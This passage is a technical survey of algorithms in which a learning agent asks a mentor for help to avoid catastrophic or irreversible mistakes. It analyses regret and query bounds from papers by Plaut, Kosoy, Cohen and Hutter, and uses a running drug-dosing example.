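Isolated exceptions also forced KWIK learners to abstain on nearly every new input. Local generalization avoids this problem because a mistake does little harm when the mentor took the same action on a similar input.

### Why an unrestricted mentor is too hard to copy

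Even with local generalization, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the mentor's policy can be anything. In the proof, inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], which we divide into f equal sections. A coin flip decides which of two actions is right in each section. The right action has a payoff of 1 everywhere. The wrong action's payoff falls linearly from 1 at the edges of the section to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

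Since both actions are equally safe at the edges of each section, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent learns nothing about other sections from a query in one, so it can only guess in a section where it makes no queries.

With a million rounds, 1,000 queries, L = 1 and again about 31,600 sections, about 97% of the sections contain no query, and the agent is wrong on about half of the inputs there. A wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that round by only about 0.000008 on average, but 484,000 of them reduce the agent's chance of surviving every round to about 2%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

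The number of sections must grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T. With fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section. With as many sections as rounds, each error would reduce the chance of survival so little that an agent that was wrong every time would still survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. A suitable number of sections always exists if the number of queries is sublinear in T. The worst-case regret then tends to 1, even for an agent that knows L and the entire input sequence in advance.

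### The algorithm

The mentors in this proof can follow any pattern of actions across the sections, so their policies form a class of infinite VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class has either finite Littlestone dimension d, with no restriction on the inputs, or finite VC dimension d, with smooth inputs. Inputs are smooth when the adversary who chooses each input's distribution can't make any region more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under the uniform distribution.

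The algorithm first replaces an infinite class with a finite set of policies that approximates it well. It then runs a version of Hedge, the weighted vote behind the ordinary regret bound, but adds two reasons for asking. The user chooses a small number ε, and in each round the agent does the following:

- With probability p = 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
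- Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
- If its record contains no input within a distance of ε^(1/n) on which the mentor took the proposed action, it asks. If the record does contain one, it takes the proposed action.

The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) analysed this version of Hedge in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*. When a learner gets feedback only from k queries, its regret is usually of order T/√k. If each query also lets it take the best action, regret falls to order T²/k² once k is large enough. For a million rounds and 100,000 queries, these regrets are about 3,160 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With N policies, one of which is the mentor's, the expected number of mistakes is at most 2 ln N / p² = 2εT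 ln N.

The distance test limits how much payoff the agent can lose with each mistake. Whenever the agent acts without asking, the mentor took the same action on some input within distance ε^(1/n) of the current one. By local generalization, the agent's payoff is at most L · ε^(1/n) below the mentor's. This holds even if every policy in the class is wrong about the current input.

To combine the two limits, Plaut and colleagues use the fact that lowering some numbers between 0 and 1 reduces their product by no more than it reduces their sum. The regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times the maximum cost of one:

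expected R ≤ L · ε^(1/n) · 2εT ln N.

Suppose the doctor gives the drug at every dose above 400 mg, and the class contains the 1,000 thresholds. With a million patients and n = 1, the algorithm's standard setting is ε = 0.0001. The agent then asks about a random tenth of the patients. It also asks about any other patient unless it has seen the doctor choose the proposed treatment at a dose within 0.1 mg of the current one. The bounds give at most about 1,380 expected mistakes. If L = 1, each mistake lowers the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.0001, so that chance is at most about 14 percentage points below the doctor's. If L = 20, the regret bound is 2.8, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1.

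The distance test also triggers a limited number of queries. If the proposed action is wrong, the round already counts as one of the 1,380 mistakes. If it is right, the new input lies more than 0.1 mg from every recorded input with the same action, and only about 10,000 such inputs fit between 0 and 1,000 mg. The expected total is therefore at most about 111,000 queries.

### The rates and the number of dimensions

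For general classes, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)) and obtain

regret of order (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. With a finite Littlestone dimension, the factor 1/σ disappears. For smooth inputs, their lemmas leave up to one more factor of log T in the regret than the final theorem shows.

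The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions n grows. For n = 1, the exponent of T in the query bound is 5/6, which gives 100,000 queries in a million rounds. For n = 10, it is 41/42, which gives about 720,000. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so with d/σ = 1, including the logarithmic factor raises both figures above a million, and the bound allows the agent to ask in every round.

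For n = 1, this is mostly due to a simplification in the final formula. The logarithm applies only to the number of mistakes, and adding up the terms separately gave about 111,000 queries for the thresholds. For n = 10, separating the terms doesn't help, because the random queries alone number about 720,000, and the distance test can add about 520,000 more even if D is 1, ignoring constants. The regret bound for 1,000 policies and L = 1 is about 7 and falls below 1 only after about 10²⁴ rounds.

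Computation is also an obstacle, because the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in its finite set. For a class of Littlestone dimension 10 and a million rounds, the paper's construction can require about 10⁵⁴ policies.

### When the mentor's policy is outside the class

The theorem assumes that the class contains the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues do not analyse what happens otherwise, but a bound follows from their lemmas. Suppose the best policy in the class differs from the mentor on M rounds. The Hedge bound holds for arbitrary losses and already includes the errors of the best policy, so the expected number of mistakes rises by at most M. The limit on the cost of each mistake doesn't depend on the class at all. The added regret is therefore at most

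M · L · ε^(1/n),

and the agent asks at most M additional times. This calculation is not a theorem in the paper.

With the standard ε, the added regret tends to zero only if M grows more slowly than T^(2/(2n+1)). For n = 1 and L = 1, 100 disagreements in a million rounds add at most 0.01, but for 10,000 disagreements the bound is 1, so the guarantee is lost. The user can compensate by asking more often. Lowering ε to 0.00001 reduces the bound for 10,000 disagreements to 0.1 but requires about 430,000 queries. If the disagreements make up a fixed share of all rounds, no choice of ε both makes this bound tend to zero and keeps the number of queries sublinear.

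In the overdose example, the agent does much better than this bound. Suppose the doctor uses the alternative treatment above 900 mg, a rule that no threshold can express, and 10,000 of a million patients have doses spread evenly between 900 and 1,000 mg. As before, the weighted vote favours giving the drug at 950 mg. But the agent has never seen the doctor give the drug near 950 mg, so it asks. It also asks about every later patient on that dose, because the doctor's earlier refusals are not evidence for giving the drug.

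Only about 10 patients have doses at most 0.1 mg over the 900 mg limit, where the agent might act wrongly without asking. With L = 1, these patients add at most about 0.001 to the regret. Unlike the selective learners that matched the best threshold, this agent asks about nearly every overdose. But it never becomes fully independent, because it keeps asking about 1% of patients for as long as overdoses arrive.

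The added regret approaches the bound when the mentor's exceptions lie among inputs on which the mentor usually takes the proposed action. The agent then finds a similar input in its record and acts without asking, although each such mistake adds little regret.

For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no policy class. It divides the doses into buckets of width 1/g and asks once in each bucket that comes up. It then repeats the mentor's answer for later inputs in the same bucket. After T/g rounds in a bucket, it splits the bucket in half. The half that contains the earlier query keeps its answer, and the agent asks again when an input first falls in the other half. If the mentor's action is constant on each of K intervals that cover all inputs, then

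R ≤ 2LKT/g²,

with at most (D + 4)g queries. The agent doesn't need to know L or K.

An adversary can still force the agent into repeated mistakes near the point where the mentor switches actions, just as it could force endless mistakes with real-valued thresholds. But each time the bucket splits, the maximum loss from a mistake halves. For a million rounds with g = 10,000, D = 1 and L = 1, the agent asks at most 50,000 times. A doctor who gives the drug only between 400 and 900 mg has K = 3, so the regret is at most 0.06, whatever order the patients arrive in. The method still depends on local generalization and covers only one input dimension.

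### A fallible mentor

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal. If the doctor has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe with each patient, the doctor's chance of treating a million patients without one is about 90%. An agent with regret of at most 0.14 then has at least about a 77% chance of succeeding. Over 100 million patients, the doctor's own chance falls to about 0.005%, so even zero regret would be of little use. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that without such a mentor it may be better to avoid the application.

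The agent never sees payoffs, so it can't tell when the mentor is wrong. The mentor must also be consistent. If a tired doctor once gives the drug at 950 mg, the agent records the approval and may copy it for later patients on nearly the same dose. If the doctor otherwise refuses such doses because they are dangerous, this slip violates local generalization for any moderate L, so neither part of the guarantee applies.

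### Actions that can't be undone

In all these results, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs. In a Markov decision process (MDP), they may not, because each action leads to a new state with some probability. The agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 in every round. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies MDPs in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each acts alone from the same starting point. If the agent drives into a ditch that the mentor would have avoided, it loses reward in every remaining round.

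Without a mentor or some other assumption, no algorithm can do well here. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can only guess which is which. The exploration methods built on KWIK learning would try one of them.

The solution starts with an ordinary online learner that receives the correct action in every round, and extends it in three steps, called reductions. The first step is to ask the mentor in about k of the T rounds, chosen at random, and train the learner only on those. Because the queried rounds are a random sample, the learner's regret over all rounds is at most T/k times its regret bound for k rounds. The halving algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes on the 1,000 thresholds, so with 100,000 random queries in a million rounds, the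 expected number of mistakes is at most 90.

Adding the distance test then turns the ordinary learner into one that avoids catastrophe. If the agent asks whenever the nearest matching input is more than a distance ε away, its additive regret (the difference between the sums of payoffs) is at most L · ε times the number of mistakes. With ε = 0.0001 and L = 1, the 90 mistakes add up to a regret of at most 0.009, compared with 0.14 for the earlier algorithm at about the same number of queries.

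This improvement requires the class to contain the mentor's policy, because the halving algorithm can discard the best hypothesis after a single contradiction. The paper's concrete algorithm uses a weighted vote instead. By a calculation like the one above, M disagreements with the best policy would then add at most about 1.58 · M · L · ε to the regret.

The last step is to show that the same algorithm also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP. Plaut and colleagues divide the regret into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the limit on mistakes keeps it small. The other comes from reaching worse states than the mentor does.

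The proof bounds this second part by treating the probability that the next state falls in some chosen set as a payoff. Local generalization then applies to these probabilities, so copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes them by at most L times the distance. The agent never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every such choice of payoffs at once. In any round, the agent's and the mentor's probabilities of being in any set of states therefore differ by at most r, the bound on additive regret. This means the agent loses at most r in expected reward per round by being in worse states, or rT in total.

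The rates below use the paper's settings, k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), and omit logarithmic factors and those for L, d, σ and the size of the state space.

| | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe on shared inputs | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Reward in an MDP | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The MDP guarantee is weaker because total regret can grow without limit, and only the average per round must approach zero. One reason is that a single irreversible error can reduce reward in every later round. If r is 0.009 over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 9,000. A 0.9% chance of losing all reward from the start would reach that bound.

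For n = 10, the exponent is 21/22, which gives about 530,000 for both regret and queries in a million rounds, before the other factors are included. Plaut and colleagues note that Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same regret exponent in 2012 for MDPs where every error is recoverable, so irreversible actions don't make the exponent worse if a mentor is available. Plaut and colleagues do not consider their own algorithm ready for practical use. It has to know the policy class and measure distances between states perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

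### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing, which always earns a reward of 0. The agent's only other choice is to follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy's reward differs between two inputs by at most a constant L times the distance between them, and it is positive at one familiar input, the origin. When the agent does nothing, it learns nothing about what the policy would have earned.

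An agent that always follows its policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret when the reward falls steadily with distance from the origin and the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore explores only within a trusted region around the origin, which is larger for longer sequences, and stops following the policy where the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. For independent inputs from any fixed distribution, its regret is sublinear, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

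Caution can't help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1 and all the inputs in a million rounds lie at a distance of a million from the origin. The policy might earn 1 or lose 999,999 in every round. Trying it once could therefore add about as much regret as doing nothing for the whole million rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

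## Bayesian agents that hand control to a mentor

The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues use no prior, but to generalize they have to measure how similar two inputs are. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the environment or the mentor. After every observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent uses these updated probabilities, called the posterior, to decide when to hand control to the mentor.

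### Delegating to avoid traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent in an MDP with traps (states from which it can never recover lost reward). The agent knows the reward for each state but not which states its actions lead to. It has N equally probable hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the behaviour of the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor.

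The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward. In every state, it must also take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. These conditions don't require much skill, since an advisor that acts at random can meet them in an environment without traps.

The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff η. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor.

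As long as the true hypothesis hasn't been discarded, every action that passes this check is one the advisor sometimes takes, so it can't lead into a trap. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the N hypotheses.

The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. Typically, the advisor would take the proposed action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis, but never under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so the advisor's choice reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least order ηε on average. The uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε). For N = 10, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the proof's constants bound the expected number at about 61,000, however long the agent runs, with a 0.9% chance of discarding the true hypothesis.

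Longer horizons require a lower cutoff. For a horizon of H rounds, the bound on regret per round shrinks as H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). Ignoring a constant factor, with 10 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound becomes informative only when H exceeds about 28 million.

### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption of a finite MDP. Its world-models predict observations and rewards from the whole history, so the agent may never face the same situation twice. The agent adds world-models to a set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. This is the opposite of Rmax, which assumes the best about unknown actions.

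Such an agent would rarely explore, so it also considers what the mentor might achieve. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the expected reward of that mentor in that world. The agent defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as giving a patient more than 900 mg. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a twin that is identical until the event E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, both fit the data equally well, so no observation can rule out the twin without also ruling out the truth. If the twin is among the world-models that the agent considers, every plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore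 chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million, β must be 99.999999% to keep the risk below 1%.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent, but a program must be able to recognize it within the computing limits that apply to the world-models. The theorem doesn't distinguish dangerous events from harmless ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids being the first to give 501 mg. The theorem doesn't require the mentor to be safe, but it doesn't cover events the mentor causes. If the mentor gives 950 mg once, the theorem doesn't cover later overdoses either, because they have a precedent.

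The results on performance and queries require the agent's class of mentor models to contain the mentor's policy. If it does, the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and sometimes better. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. The probability of asking tends to zero, but the theorem doesn't limit the number of queries. If the probability fell as 1/t, for example, the agent would still ask infinitely many times.

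### Copying the mentor's choices

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes rewards and world-models. Its agent only tries to act as the mentor would, and its hypotheses are models of the mentor. The agent considers a top set of these models. A model is in the set if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and every other model at least as probable.

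The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to the mentor taking it, and asks with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives the doctor a 90% chance of prescribing a drug and another gives 60%, the agent prescribes the drug with probability 60%, chooses the alternative with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

The mentor can act randomly and may change behaviour over time, but one of the models must describe the mentor exactly. If this model has prior probability w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Writing θ for the probability of asking in a given round and |A| for the number of actions, Cohen and colleagues also prove that

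expected sum of θ³ over all rounds ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

This allows infinitely many queries, but they must become rarer. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the true model stays in the top set with 99% probability, but the bound on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹.

In a simulation, the agent needed far fewer queries than such figures suggest. It recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't fit their tastes. The agent started with about 531,000 models of the employee it was imitating. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The agent asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

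Events that are unlikely under the mentor also stay unlikely under the agent. While the true model is in the top set, the agent's own probability of taking an action can't exceed the mentor's. Asking adds at most θ times the mentor's probability, so each round can raise the probability of a sequence of events, relative to the mentor, by a factor of at most 1 + θ. If the values of θ total at most 5 on every possible history, no event is more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as it would be under the mentor.

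The general theorem is much weaker because it uses only the bound on the cubes, S. If an event within t rounds has probability p under the mentor, its probability under the agent is at most roughly t²S / (ln(1/p))³, assuming that the true model stays in the top set. Reducing the mentor's risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ lowers this bound only by a factor of eight. With the value of S above and 1,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 1 unless p is below about 10^(−158,000,000). A far better bound follows from the fact that θ is never more than 1. Each round can then at most double the probability, so after 1,000 rounds the agent's probability is at most 2^1,000, or about 10³⁰¹, times the mentor's.

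### Confidence in a wrong model

All three safety guarantees require the truth to have a positive prior probability, which is the Bayesian form of realizability. Bayes' rule only multiplies probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Kosoy's N hypotheses include the true one, and the other two papers divide by the prior probability of the truth or its twin. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about a related agent that also has to learn the reward function, makes the same assumption.

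If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the chance that its posterior ever falls to w/c is at most 1/c, because the reciprocal of that posterior does not increase on average. An agent can therefore discard very improbable hypotheses with little risk of discarding the true one. The bound does not apply to wrong hypotheses, so the agent may discard one that would have prevented a disaster.

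Suppose the doctor prescribes the drug between 400 and 900 mg and the alternative at all other doses. The imitating agent has only two models, with equal prior probabilities:

- The "threshold" model gives the doctor a 99% chance of prescribing the drug above 400 mg and a 1% chance at lower doses.
- The "never" model gives a 1% chance at every dose.

With α = 0.001, the agent asks about 98% of patients above 400 mg, where the models disagree. Each time the doctor prescribes the drug, the odds in favour of the threshold model are multiplied by 99. After two such answers, the "never" model falls to a probability of about 0.01% and drops out of the top set. With one model left, there is no disagreement, so the agent never asks again. It then gives the drug to about 99% of patients on 950 mg, all of whom the doctor would have refused.

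Only 2% of the patients above 400 mg take overdoses, so the agent almost certainly ends up with the threshold model. More patients don't help, because the agent updates its probabilities only when the doctor chooses. The distance test of Plaut and colleagues would have triggered a query at 950 mg.

Kosoy's agent can fail in the same way once it has discarded every hypothesis in which the advisor refuses overdoses. It also learns from the results of its own actions, but if 950 mg is fatal, it learns this only after giving the dose. The pessimistic agent fails if its only world-models are "the drug helps above 400 mg" and "the drug never helps". After enough ordinary patients, the first model's posterior probability alone exceeds β, so even the agent's worst case predicts that an overdose will help. The agent also expects no benefit from deferring to a doctor who refuses overdoses.

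The pessimistic agent has some protection if its class contains a twin for every world-model, as Cohen and Hutter assume for their safety theorem. Suppose the posterior settles on a wrong world-model whose twin started with one hundredth of its weight. Until the first overdose, the twin keeps about 1% of the posterior, so an agent with β = 99.9% still considers it. This follows from the same argument as the theorem, but Cohen and Hutter don't prove a general result for a class without the true environment.

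### A very large class

One reply is to include so many hypotheses that the truth is almost certainly among them. Cohen and Hutter note that a countable class can contain every world-model that a program can simulate, which would make it harmless to assume that the class contains the truth. But the agent then can't calculate its posterior in practice, and their method is tractable only for very simple classes. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the class to programs that run in linear time, which makes the imitating agent computable, but it still has to compare an enormous number of programs.

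A large class also makes each prior probability tiny. A common choice gives a program of b bits a weight proportional to 2^(−b). For the imitating agent, α must be smaller than w, so the bound on queries grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the true model takes 100 bits to write, about 12 characters of text, and α = w/100, the bound for two actions is about 10¹²⁸.

Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can help. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half the other, a single demonstration nearly doubles the probability of the truth. Eighty such demonstrations would raise that probability from 2^(−100) to about 2^(−20), or one in a million. But models that differ only above 900 mg make the same predictions for all other patients, so ordinary demonstrations can't separate them.

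Cohen and colleagues expect any computational model of a real mentor to be somewhat wrong. They consider it plausible, but don't prove, that the agent will rarely cause a given bad event if the best approximation in the class rarely causes it. In the two-model example, the better approximation prescribes overdoses.

### Hypotheses that allow several outcomes

A hypothesis that predicts less is also more likely to be true. For example, it could predict improvement between 400 and 900 mg and make no prediction above 900 mg. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel, is meant to deal with non-realizability in reinforcement learning. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

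*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) studies a simpler version without probabilities. Kosoy's motivation, given in a post about the paper, is that a learner might build a model one part at a time, which requires some notion of a partial model. In one of her examples, the laws of physics limit how a car can move, but the learner makes no assumptions about what the driver will do.

Each hypothesis h assigns to every input x a set h(x) of allowed labels. An adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from the class. In each round, the learner sees x and predicts a set P of labels, and the adversary reveals one label y from h*(x). The prediction is correct if

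y ∈ P ⊆ h*(x).

The set must contain the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. In the drug example, suppose the true hypothesis h* allows only "no improvement" up to 400 mg, only "improvement" from 400 to 900 mg, and both above 900 mg. Predicting both labels at 500 mg is a mistake even if the patient improves. At 950 mg, predicting both is always correct, while predicting only "improvement" is a mistake if the patient does not improve.

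Predicting both labels is similar to abstaining, but it counts as a mistake wherever the true hypothesis allows only one. The learner doesn't find out about these mistakes, because it sees only one label and not the whole set h*(x).

This makes learning much harder. Suppose there are 1,000 doses and 1,000 hypotheses, each of which allows only improvement at its own special dose and both labels at all others. The adversary repeats the first dose. While the learner predicts both labels, the patient improves, and each of these predictions is a mistake if this is the correct hypothesis's special dose. If the learner predicts only improvement, the patient gets worse. That mistake eliminates just one hypothesis, and the adversary moves on to the next dose. This can force 999 mistakes, compared with at most 9 for 1,000 ordinary hypotheses.

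Two measures determine how the number of mistakes grows over T rounds. One is the ordinary Littlestone dimension, calculated as if the learner saw the whole allowed set after each round. The other, the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force when it reveals only one allowed label. Kosoy shows that there are three possible growth rates:

- If both dimensions are finite, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit.
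- If only the ordinary dimension is finite, the number of mistakes grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.
- If both are infinite, it grows in proportion to T.

The middle rate arises when the number of doses is unlimited and one is again special. A learner can predict both labels at each dose until it has seen √T improvements and no failures there, then predict only improvement until a patient on that dose gets worse. It makes at most √T mistakes at the special dose. Each mistake at another dose requires √T earlier rounds at that dose, so there are at most √T of those too. Over a million rounds, the total is at most 2,000 mistakes.

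The class must still contain a hypothesis that allows every label that occurs. Kosoy doesn't cover the case where none does, but reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't work there. Adding a hypothesis that allows everything would ensure that the class contains a true one, but a learner can match that hypothesis by predicting both labels every time, which gives a doctor no information.

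Even limited vagueness in its hypotheses can prevent a learner from finding a useful pattern. In the overdose example, if every hypothesis in the class allows both labels above 900 mg, the learner can keep predicting both there without making a mistake, even after 10,000 overdoses have all done harm. Adding a correct hypothesis that rules out improvement above 900 mg would force the learner to be more specific, because the guarantee holds for every hypothesis that the labels never contradict.

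Vagueness also weakens guarantees about reward. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents but doesn't address computational efficiency. Regret is measured against the highest reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. Suppose the drug is worth 1 if the patient improves and −1 if the patient gets worse, while the alternative treatment is worth 0. A hypothesis that is vague only above 900 mg guarantees 490,000 per million patients, from the 49% with doses between 400 and 900 mg. The agent loses no reward from this vagueness if the drug is harmful at higher doses, but if the drug helps there, the agent could miss another 10,000. If the hypothesis is vague at every dose, the guaranteed reward is 0, and an agent that never gives the drug has no regret.
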